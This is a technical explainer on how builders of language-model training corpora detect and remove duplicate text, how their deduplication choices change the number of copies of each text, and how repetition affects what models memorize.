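Corpus builders have to compare pages with each other to find copies, because quality filters evaluate each page separately and cannot detect that two pages contain the same essay. No single method finds every kind of copy.

### Exact matching

The simplest method hashes every document and discards any whose hash has already appeared. *The Nordic Pile* (2023), which describes a corpus of Nordic languages, treats this as a low-compute first step that leaves less work for slower methods.

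Exact matching misses a repost that differs only in its headline. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares methods on 13,197 messages people sent to a chatbot. Exact matching flagged 5.81 percent as duplicates, while MinHash, the usual method for near-duplicates, flagged 31.32 percent. Web corpora have the same problem. C4's builders had removed exact repeats of three-sentence passages. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) still reports entire domains of near-duplicates in it, including all 4,883 pages from hairtechkearney.com and all 1,786 from keywordsking.com.

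### How much two texts share

To measure partial overlap, builders break each text into overlapping word sequences. Take two invented sentences:

- The council hid the report from the public last year.
- The council hid the report from the press last year.

Each has ten words and therefore eight three-word sequences. Five of these, from "the council hid" to "report from the", occur in both sentences. The other three in each sentence contain "public" or "press" and occur only there. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences in both texts together:

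$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{5}{11}\approx 0.45$$

One changed word matters this much only because the sentences are short. A 1,000-word article has 996 five-word sequences, the length most corpus builders use, and changing one word affects at most five of them, so the similarity stays at about 0.99.

Some corpus builders also remove superficial differences before comparing pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes converting text to lowercase and stripping punctuation and accents for RefinedWeb, an English corpus made from Common Crawl.

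### MinHash

Comparing every pair of pages in a web corpus is impractical because three million pages form about 4.5 trillion pairs. MinHash replaces each document with a short list of numbers that can be used to estimate its similarity to other documents.

A hash function gives every word sequence a number that is effectively random but always the same for the same sequence. For each document, MinHash keeps only the smallest of these numbers. The two sentences above contain 11 different sequences between them, and each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The sentences have the same minimum only if that sequence is one of the five they share, so the chance of a match is 5/11, which is exactly their Jaccard similarity. The same reasoning works for any two documents.

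With one hash function, the minimums of two pages either match or don't, so dataset builders use many functions and estimate the pages' similarity as the share of minimums that match. FineWeb uses 112, which reduces every document to 112 numbers, whatever its length.

Comparing these lists pair by pair would still take too long. Builders therefore divide each list into *b* buckets of *r* hashes and look for documents that agree on every hash in at least one bucket. A program can find them by grouping identical buckets, without examining every pair. For two documents with similarity *s*, all *r* hashes in a given bucket match with probability *s<sup>r</sup>*. The chance that no bucket matches completely is (1 − *s<sup>r</sup>*)<sup>*b*</sup>, so the chance of finding the pair is

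$$P=1-(1-s^r)^b$$

| Similarity | FineWeb: 14 buckets of 8 | RefinedWeb: 450 buckets of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% | over 99.99% |

The main text of the RefinedWeb paper gives its deduplication settings as 20 buckets of 450 hashes, but the appendix lists 450 buckets of 20. The appendix must be right. With 450 hashes per bucket, even two documents with a similarity of 0.99 would match only about 20 percent of the time, and the method would miss nearly all near-duplicates.

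RefinedWeb's 9,000 hashes distinguish page pairs just above the similarity threshold from those just below it more reliably than FineWeb's 112. But they require about 80 times as many hash calculations, and Penedo and colleagues judged that using less computation for FineWeb was worth the extra uncertainty.

*FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy the bucket shortcut loses. On 3 million Common Crawl pages, comparing every pair of MinHash lists took five days, while a standard bucket-based program took two hours and found 92 percent of the near-duplicates with a similarity of at least 0.7.

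### How matches form clusters

If document A matches B and B matches C, most corpus builders put all three in one duplicate cluster, whether or not A and C match. This often helps, because a repost that doesn't match the original may match another repost. But it can also join documents that have little in common.

Suppose a blogger revises an essay five times and replaces a different tenth of it each time. Consecutive versions have a similarity of about 0.82, and FineWeb's settings would match them 96 percent of the time. The first and last versions share only half their text and would almost never match directly. But the matches between consecutive versions will usually link all six into one cluster, and the builder will keep only one.

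Shared boilerplate can also cause different texts to be grouped as duplicates. One of the eight largest clusters in RefinedWeb came from an opera shop's website, whose pages had different content but the same large footer. Deduplication could remove most of the posts from a site that adds a long footer to short posts, even if every post is original.

Builders can reduce such errors by checking candidate pairs before they form clusters. For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues skipped this check because they cared more about finding duplicates than about avoiding false matches. The *Olmo 3* team computed the actual Jaccard similarity for its web pages. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) requires a pair to have an estimated similarity of at least 0.8 to join a cluster. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, adds a check based on edit distance, the number of changes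 needed to turn one text into another. Unlike Jaccard similarity, edit distance takes full account of word order. These checks remove false matches, but a chain of real matches, like the six versions of the essay, would still pass.

### Suffix arrays

MinHash compares whole documents, so it can miss a passage that two otherwise different pages share. A suffix array can find such passages. To build one, a program joins the corpus into one long text and sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there, which puts repeated passages next to each other. In "the old lie the old tale", the positions that begin "the old lie" and "the old tale" become neighbours, and comparing them shows that "the old" occurs twice.

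The RefinedWeb team used a suffix array after MinHash to cut repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. MinHash leaves one document from each cluster, but this step removes every copy of a passage, including the original. If two copies of an essay escape MinHash, the suffix array may delete the essay from both pages. The method also needs all the text in memory at once. The team split Common Crawl into 100 parts and still needed machines with up to about 2 terabytes of memory.

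Small edits can break a copied passage into stretches too short to match. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, looked for these near-copies in SlimPajama, whose builders had already removed near-duplicate documents. They picked 100 passages that each still appeared word for word about 1,000 times. By scanning 5 percent of the corpus, they estimated that each passage also had about 4,000 near-copies that differed by no more than 14 token edits. After they simulated removing 50-token matches, each passage still had an average of 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of the original.

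Shilov and colleagues chose these passages because they were heavily repeated, so the counts do not describe typical text. Their examples include Wikipedia articles about French communes, which follow a template. The study still shows that removing near-duplicate documents can leave thousands of copies of a passage in a corpus.

### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter records which items a program has processed without storing the items themselves. It is a long row of bits, all initially 0. To add an item, the program computes several hashes, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item, the program looks up the bits at that item's positions. If any bit is 0, the item is definitely new. If all are 1, the item is probably a repeat, although other items may have set the same bits by coincidence.

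For *n* items and a false alarm rate of *p*, the filter needs

$$m=-\frac{n\ln p}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

bits. At the 1 percent rate used in *RedPajama* (2024), a billion documents require only about 1.2 gigabytes.

The copies a Bloom filter catches depend on the unit of text it checks. RedPajama's filter checked whole documents, so it found only exact copies. Dolma also checked paragraphs, which lets a filter catch an article's unchanged paragraphs under a new headline. The method in *DataComp-LM* (2024) checks short word sequences and removes a paragraph or document if enough of its sequences are already in the filter. Those sequences can come from many different documents, so this method can flag a page assembled from ten sources even if it does not closely resemble any of them.

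*LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2024) compared these approaches on 50,000 scientific documents. The duplicates were papers converted to text by a different program or cut short at random. MinHash found 70 to 90 percent of them, and Dolma's paragraph matching found less than 40 percent. The DataComp-LM method found more than MinHash but produced more false matches, and it took almost three hours.

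The gap between MinHash and paragraph matching may be smaller for web reposts, because a scraper can copy a web page's paragraphs perfectly, while converting a PDF to text introduces errors throughout. Khan and colleagues also tuned MinHash to match documents with a similarity of only 0.5, measured on single words. FineWeb's settings are much stricter and would probably miss more of the shortened papers.

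Corpus builders can also combine MinHash with Bloom filters. Khan and colleagues stored MinHash buckets in Bloom filters, which cut the time to process 39 million papers from 37 hours to three and the storage from over 200 gigabytes to 11, with nearly the same accuracy.

### Matching by meaning

The methods so far depend on shared wording. Texts can also be compared by meaning, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) applies a common procedure of this kind, SemDeDup, to pages about manufacturing from FineWeb. The paper first removes near-duplicates with MinHash. It then computes an embedding for each remaining document, groups the embeddings into clusters, and removes documents that are too close to another in the same cluster. Together, MinHash and SemDeDup removed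 about 80 percent of the documents.

Running an embedding model takes far more computation than hashing. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) embedded 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data in about two days on eight high-end processors. At that speed, the full pretraining mix of roughly 25 terabytes would take about six months on the same machines. A large company could afford this, and a smaller embedding model would need less computation.

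A more serious problem is that two texts can have similar meanings without one being a copy of the other. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for training examples that posed the same problem as a question in a test of AI ability. Among the closest 0.1 percent of matches for each question, almost none at the lower end of the range were real duplicates, compared with 60 to 85 percent of those with similarity scores above 0.8. A corpus builder who relied on embeddings alone might therefore treat a conspiracy essay and a detailed rebuttal as copies, since both discuss the same events and people.

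### Five copies of one article

The table applies these methods to five copies of an invented 1,000-word article. The MinHash results assume five-word sequences and FineWeb's settings.

| Copy | Document hash | MinHash | Suffix array | Paragraph Bloom filter | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New 50-word header | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second half replaced | No | Rarely | Shared half | Shared half | Perhaps |
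| Translation | No | No | No | No | With a multilingual model |
| AI paraphrase | No | Almost never | Long unchanged passages only | Unchanged paragraphs only | Probably |

Exact copies are easy to find if text extraction removes the menus and other material that each site adds. Any of that material left behind makes the copy a near-duplicate.

Adding a header keeps all 996 original sequences and creates 50 new ones, so the similarity is 996/1,046, or 0.95, and MinHash will almost certainly find the pair. Copies of short texts are more likely to be missed. Adding the same header to a 150-word post lowers the similarity to about 0.74 and the chance of a match to about 75 percent.

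When a farm replaces the second half of the article, the two versions share about 496 of 1,496 sequences, a similarity of 0.33. MinHash would find only about one such pair in 500. A suffix array would find the shared half because it is one long passage. If the farm replaced every second sentence, most of the remaining sentences would be shorter than 50 tokens, so the suffix array would miss them too.

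A complete copy can have an equally low similarity if the page contains enough other text. Suppose a forum user posts the whole article unchanged and 2,000 words of replies follow. The similarity is again about 0.33. MinHash would usually keep both pages, and each would add to the article's exposure count.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918 and measures the partial copying that remained after deduplication. After MinHash had removed documents with a similarity of at least 0.8, about 6 percent of a sample of 2,944 documents still had at least half of their content elsewhere in the corpus. Old books and newspapers differ from web pages, so the rate for reposts could be much higher or lower.

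A translation shares almost no word sequences with its original, apart from names and numbers, and corpus builders often do not compare pages across languages at all. *FineWeb2* and *The Nordic Pile* both describe removing near-duplicates separately for each language. A Pravda article published in 20 languages would therefore remain in all 20, although copies within each language could still match.

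AI paraphrases usually keep too little of the original wording for MinHash to detect them. Shilov and colleagues had three language models paraphrase 100-token passages and counted the four-token sequences that survived. GPT-4o kept an average of 29 out of 97, while Llama 3 8B kept fewer than 8. If the paraphrase is about as long as the original, 29 shared sequences give a similarity of roughly 0.18. At that level, FineWeb's settings would detect about one such pair in 65,000. A match would be even less likely in practice because FineWeb compares five-word sequences, which are longer.

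*DecomposeRL* (2026), a system that checks factual claims, added an embedding step because MinHash missed paraphrased claims. Spiesberger and colleagues tested MinHash combined with a search for shared 13-token sequences on duplicates they had already confirmed. The combination removed 0.09 percent of the duplicates for one set of programming problems and none for another. Many of those duplicates shared only the underlying task, so they were harder to match than a paraphrased news article would be.

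## What deduplication does to the number of copies

After a matching method groups the copies of a text, the corpus builder has to decide how many to keep. In 2024 the FineWeb team got better training data by keeping one copy per snapshot than by keeping one overall. Since then, some builders have left copies in place, while others have removed as many as they can and then repeated selected texts on purpose.

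### The FineWeb experiments

Earlier dataset builders often removed copies only within each source, such as Common Crawl or GitHub, because this was simpler and needed less memory. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) argues for global deduplication instead, because the same text can appear in several sources. Penedo and colleagues also expected global deduplication to help when they built FineWeb.

"The FineWeb Datasets" describes a deduplication run on 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which held about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. The run worked backwards from the newest snapshot and removed each page that matched one in a snapshot already processed. This left 4 trillion tokens, and the oldest snapshots lost as much as 90 percent of their text.

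They trained small models on 350 billion tokens sampled from each version of the data and averaged the models' scores on eight benchmarks. Models trained on the globally deduplicated data scored little better than those trained on the data with all its copies, and far worse than those trained on RefinedWeb.

Penedo and colleagues then examined one old snapshot, from late 2013. Global deduplication had kept 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text by itself, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on the kept text and another on the removed text. The model trained on the removed text performed better. When they looked through the data, they found more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages in the kept text. They later used the kept text as their example of poor data when designing new quality filters.

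Finally, they deduplicated each snapshot separately. This kept 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched RefinedWeb.

### Why removing more copies made the data worse

The order in which the team processed the snapshots explains much of the 2013 result. If a page was still online years later, deduplication kept its newer capture and removed the one from 2013. The text left in the 2013 snapshot was mostly text that the crawler never captured again, probably including many short-lived spam pages.

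Global deduplication gives every distinct text in a corpus the same weight. Suppose a crawl contains 100 good articles, each captured in 20 snapshots, and 1,000 junk pages, each captured once. Per-snapshot deduplication keeps 2,000 records of the articles, so junk makes up a third of the documents. Global deduplication keeps only 100 of those records, which raises the share of junk to 91 percent.

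Penedo and colleagues suggest that deduplication helps mostly by removing the largest clusters, which contain hundreds of thousands of documents. They think removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 documents, roughly the number of snapshots, can do harm.

The FineWeb team also tried four lighter kinds of global deduplication on the 20 trillion tokens. Keeping one document per web address left 5.6 trillion, and three ways of deleting repeated lines left between 2.9 and 4.4 trillion. All four resulted in worse models than training on the original 20 trillion. The first result also shows that the repeat captures remaining in FineWeb made it about 3.6 times as large as it would be with one capture per address. This is close to the 3.8 captures per address that Li and colleagues found for English state media.

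Per-snapshot deduplication in effect gives more weight to text that stays online. An extremist site that has been online for ten years gains as much from this as a university's site does, although pages that last for years may well be better, on average, than pages that disappear within a month.

### Repeating texts according to their number of copies

A builder can also remove copies globally and use the number removed to decide how often to repeat each text. Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *TxT360*, deduplicated 99 snapshots and 14 other sources together, which left about 5 trillion tokens. They advise against training on that corpus as it stands. Their recipe repeats texts that had more copies, which expands the corpus to more than 15 trillion tokens. It uses these weights, with a weight of 1 implied for unique texts:

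| Copies found | Times the text appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2–5 | 3 |
| 6–100 | 5 |
| 101–1,000 | 8 |
| More than 1,000 | 10 |

The weights rise much more slowly than the number of copies. A text with 6,000 copies appears only twice as often as one with 20.

Tang and colleagues trained the same kind of model on 1.5 trillion tokens from their corpus and on 1.5 trillion from FineWeb, and the model trained on their corpus did better on several measures. The weights may not account for the whole difference, because their corpus also includes material such as research papers, court opinions and Wikipedia.

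The published *TxT360* data includes the number of copies of each text and, for most texts, the snapshots the copies came from. One sample record, a page about LG televisions, had 166 copies from 57 snapshots, or about three per snapshot, which suggests that more than one address carried the text. An auditor could look up an English extremist essay in the same way, although the records do not list the domains of the copies.

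*FineWeb2* criticizes these weights because they favor the most-copied texts, which its builders found to be of lower quality. They ran their quality filters on the deduplicated data and calculated the share of documents removed at each recorded cluster size.

In French, the filters removed a higher than average share of both the texts that had only one copy and the most-copied texts, including the top 0.1 percent. Texts between those extremes passed more often. The builders found a similar pattern in most other languages they checked, though the best cluster size depended on how much text the language had. Zyphra, an AI company that compared several English corpora, also found that large clusters usually contain poor material, such as repeated advertisements and license agreement templates.

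The FineWeb2 builders turned these removal rates into weights. The cluster size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, so its texts appear ten times, and every size with a removal rate above the overall rate gets 1. The other sizes fall in between. If the scale between the two is linear, the weight for cluster size *c* is

$$w(c)=1+9\,\frac{\bar r-r(c)}{\bar r-r_{\min}}$$

where *r(c)* is the removal rate at that size, *r̄* is the overall rate and *r*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest rate at any size. Suppose the filters remove 50 percent of all documents and 30 percent at the best cluster size. A size with a 40 percent removal rate would then get a weight of 5.5.

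The builders tested this scheme, which they call rehydration, by training separate models for nine languages. It generally improved benchmark scores, even in languages where deduplication alone had made little difference.

A text's weight depends on how other texts with the same number of copies did in the filters. If most texts with 15 copies are sound journalism, a conspiracy article with 15 copies that passes the filters gets the same high weight.

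### What other corpora keep

Some corpora can retain several copies of a text because their builders deduplicate the data in parts. *DataComp-LM* describes one such corpus, the English DCLM-Baseline. Zyphra notes that its builders divided the data into ten parts and removed copies only within each, so a text could survive once in every part. Zyphra also found a cluster of nearly a million documents that seemed to come from advertisements, so the method had missed some copies within the parts too.

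A 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on DCLM-Baseline still outperformed similar models trained on other open corpora on benchmarks. The builders had also kept only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier scored highest, so the remaining copies were mostly of text the classifier favored.

Developers who filter heavily may run short of text and train on the same corpus several times. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) finds that up to ten passes over a heavily filtered corpus can produce a better model than one pass over a corpus ten times as large, if the developer adjusts the training method. With ten passes, the model sees every document ten times as often, including any fringe text that survived the filters. The paper also reports that using a quality classifier to choose how often each document appears works better than relying on the number of copies alone.

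*Olmo 3* describes a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality, but the Dolma 3 team discarded this information and used a classifier to choose which texts to repeat, up to seven times. Removing exact copies within each snapshot cut the number of filtered documents by 24 percent, and removing them across snapshots cut a further 43 percent of the original number. Most of the exact copies were therefore spread over different snapshots, so deduplicating each snapshot separately would have left them in place.

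However, for the near-duplicate step, the team divided the 12.7 billion remaining documents into 32 parts and compared documents only within each part, so as many as 32 slightly different copies of a text could get through.

The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* removes duplicates across all of a model's pretraining data. When two documents match, it keeps the one that ranks higher by source and quality. If the builders rank newspapers above unknown sites, the pipeline will keep a newspaper's article over a content farm's copy of it. A fringe essay may have no reputable copy, in which case the pipeline keeps whichever copy ranks highest.

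*UltraData-Code* (2026) describes a much more permissive rule, used for program code rather than web pages. The rule keeps half of the files in each duplicate cluster, so a file with 1,000 copies still has 500. If applied to web text, it would preserve nearly all the advantage a text gains from mass copying.

### What the benchmarks did not test

Most of these builders chose or defended their methods with benchmark scores. FineWeb's eight benchmarks test common sense, everyday reasoning, and knowledge of school and university subjects. The Olmo 3 team tuned its repetition and topic mix on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and code. None of these tests measures which political views a model expresses or whether it endorses a conspiracy theory. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on academic benchmarks, and *FineWeb2* says its tests do not measure bias. A change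 in deduplication could raise a fringe text's exposure count tenfold with little change in the scores.

The FineWeb experiments also exposed the test models to very little repetition. Penedo and colleagues give an extreme example, a corpus of 20 trillion tokens made of 100 identical snapshots. Every document in it has 100 copies, but a sample of 350 billion tokens would contain fewer than two copies of each on average. Real documents have fewer copies. A text with 20 copies in the 20 trillion tokens would appear an average of 0.35 times in a sample of that size, while training on the whole corpus would expose a model to it 20 times. The experiments are good evidence about which pages make useful training data, but weak evidence about the effects of training a large model on every copy, particularly how much of the text it memorizes.

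### Two texts under each method

Suppose text A is on 300 web pages and text B is on one. The crawler captures every page in the same 20 snapshots, so the archive holds 6,000 records of A and 20 of B. Assume every record passes the quality filters, the matching method finds every copy of each text with no false matches, and the model trains once on the finished corpus.

In a second version of the example, someone has rewritten 30 of A's 300 copies so thoroughly that each matches only repeat captures of itself.

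| Treatment | Text B | Text A | Text A, 30 copies rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 20 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Per snapshot | 20 | 20 | 620 |
| Global | 1 | 1 | 31 |
| Global, then TxT360's weights | 5 | 10 | 160 |

A has 6,000 copies and B has 20, so without deduplication A appears 300 times as often. Both kinds of deduplication erase that advantage when all the copies match. TxT360 restores a small part of it by giving A's cluster a weight of 10 and B's a weight of 5.

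Rewriting a tenth of the copies restores much more. Per-snapshot deduplication keeps 20 records of the 270 matching pages and all 600 records of the 30 rewritten pages. Global deduplication keeps one record of the matching pages and one of each rewritten page. With TxT360's weights, the text of the matching pages still appears 10 times, and each rewritten version appears 5 times. Under all three methods, A now appears 31 or 32 times as often as B.

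The last column counts every document that carries A's argument in some form. The original wording appears only 20, 1, or 10 times, depending on the method, so the rewritten copies could affect the views a model expresses more than its ability to recite the text.

FineWeb2's scheme could even favor B. If clusters of 6,000 are among the most-copied in their language, A gets a weight of 1, while B's cluster of 20 could get as much as 10. Each rewritten version of A would also belong to a cluster of 20, so 30 versions could together appear as many as 300 times.

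These counts also depend on the assumption that the crawler captures all the pages in the same 20 snapshots. Per-snapshot deduplication keeps one record for every snapshot that contains at least one copy. If the captures of A's 300 pages were scattered at random over FineWeb's 96 snapshots, nearly every snapshot would contain one, and A would keep about 96 records while B kept 20. Reposts can also cause a text to keep appearing in new snapshots after its original site has gone offline.

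Reposting would have a larger effect if a builder deduplicated each snapshot and then kept one document per address, as in one of FineWeb's unsuccessful tests. The first step would keep one random copy of A from each of the 20 snapshots, usually from a different site. Those 20 copies would have about 19 different addresses, so about 19 would survive the second step. Only one of B's 20 copies would survive, because they all share one address.

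For Dolma 3, the number of copies left depends on small differences between them. If all 6,000 records of A were identical, one would remain, but if each of the 300 sites added its own header, 300 versions would survive the removal of exact copies. These would be distributed at random among the 32 parts and would almost certainly leave one copy in each. The final step, which cuts long repeated passages within a new set of parts, might reduce the 32 copies to about 25. B would leave one record if its 20 captures were identical. The quality classifier could then exclude both texts or repeat each record up to seven times, so A could appear as many as 175 times and B at most seven.

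## How repetition makes a model memorize text

Deduplication can leave one, 20, or several hundred copies of a fringe text in a corpus. Several research teams have measured how the number of copies affects memorization, first with texts that happened to repeat in a corpus and later with texts they planted themselves.

### The completion test

The standard way to test for memorization is to give a model the beginning of a training text and compare its continuation with the original. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of passages up to 500 tokens long. They generated the continuation by taking the most probable token at every step. They counted a passage as memorized only if all 50 tokens, about 25 words in their data, matched the original.

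Prompting a model with the start of a passage and checking whether it produces the expected ending can miss memorized text. A 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent of the passages from a 50-token prompt and 65 percent from a 450-token prompt. A model may also continue with a different training text that starts the same way. For passages that appeared 100 times in the training data, 15.8 percent of outputs matched the expected ending, but 32.6 percent appeared somewhere in the training data.

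*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) distinguishes memorization, in which a model stores text, from extraction, in which the model reproduces it. Successful extraction is evidence of memorization, but a failed attempt does not rule it out.

### Telling memorization from guessing

A model can continue a list of consecutive numbers or a stock phrase without having seen that text. To estimate how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of them, while a model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40 percent. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

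Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They tested a single model, OLMo 2 32B, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended.

| Continuation | Passages in the training data | Estimated rate for unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

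With 10-token continuations, about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be guessing. With 50 tokens, the model completed only one of the newer passages, and that passage contained text from the training data. Long matches are therefore much better evidence of memorization, and Llama's almost word-for-word continuation of the RT article is hard to explain as a guess.

Cooper and colleagues also found that models memorize much more than they readily reproduce. They calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would produce each 50-token stretch of *The Da Vinci Code*, and compared it with the highest probability for any new prose in a later book by the same author. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of the novel, but only 12.3 percent was likely to be generated word for word within 100,000 attempts. Best-selling novels are copied and quoted many times online, so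 this result does not show what a model learns from a single copy.

### What the early studies found

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* was among the first papers to test whether removing copies reduces memorization. It compares three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. Each model generated 100,000 samples without a prompt. The table gives the share of each model's output that belonged to 50-token passages copied from the training data.

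| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication cut copying by a factor of 6 to 14, which the paper rounds to ten. One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations appeared 61,036 times in the original corpus. Given the first 32 tokens of a text that had duplicates, the model trained on the original corpus closely reproduced the rest more than 40 percent of the time. The two models trained on deduplicated data did so less often, but they still copied texts that had duplicates in the original corpus more often than they copied unique texts, probably because deduplication had missed some copies.

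Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how duplication in the training data affects how often models reproduce text. They had models write freely and counted how often 100-character sequences from the training data appeared. On average, a sequence with 10 copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If output followed frequency in the training data, the ratio would be 10. However, models almost never regenerated sequences with a single copy, and even heavily duplicated sequences appeared less often in the output than in the training data.

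Doubling the number of training passes over the same corpus roughly tripled regeneration of training text at every level of duplication. Repeated passes over a heavily filtered corpus could therefore strengthen memorization of any fringe text left in it.

Carlini and colleagues measured the share of passages a model can complete when prompted. They tested GPT-Neo models on passages from The Pile, with 1,000 passages in each range of copy counts, up to about 900 copies. The share rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each tenfold increase in copies added about the same number of percentage points. Given 150 tokens of context, a model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6 percent of the passages that had 100 copies. Making the model ten times larger added 19 percentage points to the average share completed across all the passages.

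This slower growth is consistent with Kandpal and colleagues' result. They counted how often a model produces a text unprompted, and that count can keep rising long after the model can complete the text from a prompt.

Deduplication also helped less with the most-copied texts. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, removing exact repeats cut the share that models memorized from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. Carlini and colleagues found no benefit for passages with more than about 100 copies, which they attribute to imperfect deduplication.

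The OPT models were trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with The Pile. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller share of The Pile than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. Deduplication could explain this, but so could other differences between the corpora.

### When repetition makes the whole model worse

Repetition can also reduce a model's general ability. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90 percent were unique and 10 percent came from repeating a small subset. When that subset was 0.1 percent of the data and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as one with 400 million, according to the abstract, or nearly 340 million, according to the detailed results.

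Repeating text a few times did little damage, and so did repeating a tiny subset very many times. The damage was greatest in between, where Hernandez and colleagues suspect the repeated text was small enough to memorize but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity.

A single fringe text could not do this, because the repeated subset contained 100 million tokens, whereas 600 copies of a 1,000-token essay total 600,000. The result matters more for a corpus full of duplicates, or for a developer who repeats a favored source many times. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) studies repeated passes over a whole corpus and finds that how much worse they are than training on fresh text depends on the number of extra passes multiplied by the model's size and divided by the amount of unique text.

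### Planting texts in the training data

Texts that naturally have many copies differ from other texts in ways that affect memorization. Carlini and colleagues found that another family of models completed passages with 138 to 158 copies more easily than passages with 159 to 196, because many of the passages with fewer copies were mostly blank space. Planting texts at random avoids this problem.

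In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted book passages, Wikipedia passages, biographies and test questions in the DCLM-Baseline corpus. They first removed documents that already matched these texts, then randomly assigned each text to appear between 0 and 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

The larger models memorized more at the same number of copies. The number of copies needed for a measurable effect depended on the test. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably improved its predictions of the passage, but a difference in exact recitation appeared only at 16. On three sets of test questions, a single copy raised accuracy. With 16 copies of a biography, the same model supplied missing personal details with nearly 100 percent accuracy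 if the prompt contained most of the other details, but did much worse when given only the person's name.

Timing also affected memorization. When the planted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, a 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten them by the end. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than when they were spread throughout training. A fringe text that appears late in training could therefore have more effect than its number of repetitions suggests.

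Wei and colleagues also trained models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. At high copy counts, the larger of these models was better at answering questions that gave only the person's name. It had learned facts it could use in new contexts, and rewritten reposts might have the same effect. But training on paraphrased test questions did not help the model answer the originals.

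A developer can also change the training method to prevent recitation. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that after 128 exposures, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model reproduced most planted book passages almost word for word, scoring above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Models trained with a method called Goldfish Loss stayed below 0.4. Goldfish Loss leaves about 2 percent of tokens out of the training signal, so the model never directly learns to predict them, which breaks the chain of tokens that recitation needs.

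*Apertus* used this method for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both models scored about 0.18 on planted passages at every exposure level, no higher than on unrelated books. Training on a text many times therefore does not guarantee that a model can recite it. But the method targets exact wording, and these scores do not show whether the models learned the text's claims.

### Repetition in more recent models

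*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) applies the completion test to ordinary training text in several open models. For two of these models, the table gives the share of attempts that produced the correct 50-token continuation.

| Times the passage occurs in the training data | Comma | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 2–9 times | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 10 or more times | 48.5% | 2.8% |

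Both models reproduced frequent passages more often, but the increase for Comma is based on only 26 passages. The highest-frequency group also has no upper limit, so it could include boilerplate with thousands of copies. The Olmo 3 result is based on 211 passages and shows that a text can occur at least ten times and still be hard to extract. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) likewise finds that models with 3 billion parameters need substantial repetition before they reproduce book passages.

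### What near-duplicates and paraphrases add

All these counts treat a text as either a copy or not. Shilov and colleagues, who found thousands of near-copies in SlimPajama, also measured how much exact copies and near-copies each contribute to memorization. They wrote artificial 100-token passages, made altered versions and continued training four small models on them. They then tested how well the models' predictions could be used to tell passages in the training data apart from similar passages the models had not seen.

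By repeating the experiment with exact copies, they could express the effect of an altered version as a fraction of an exact copy, which they call *ρ*. If these contributions simply add up, the copies of a text are together worth

$$E_{\text{eq}}=\sum_j \rho_j$$

exact copies, where an exact copy has *ρ* = 1. The table gives results for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Version of the passage | Worth in exact copies |
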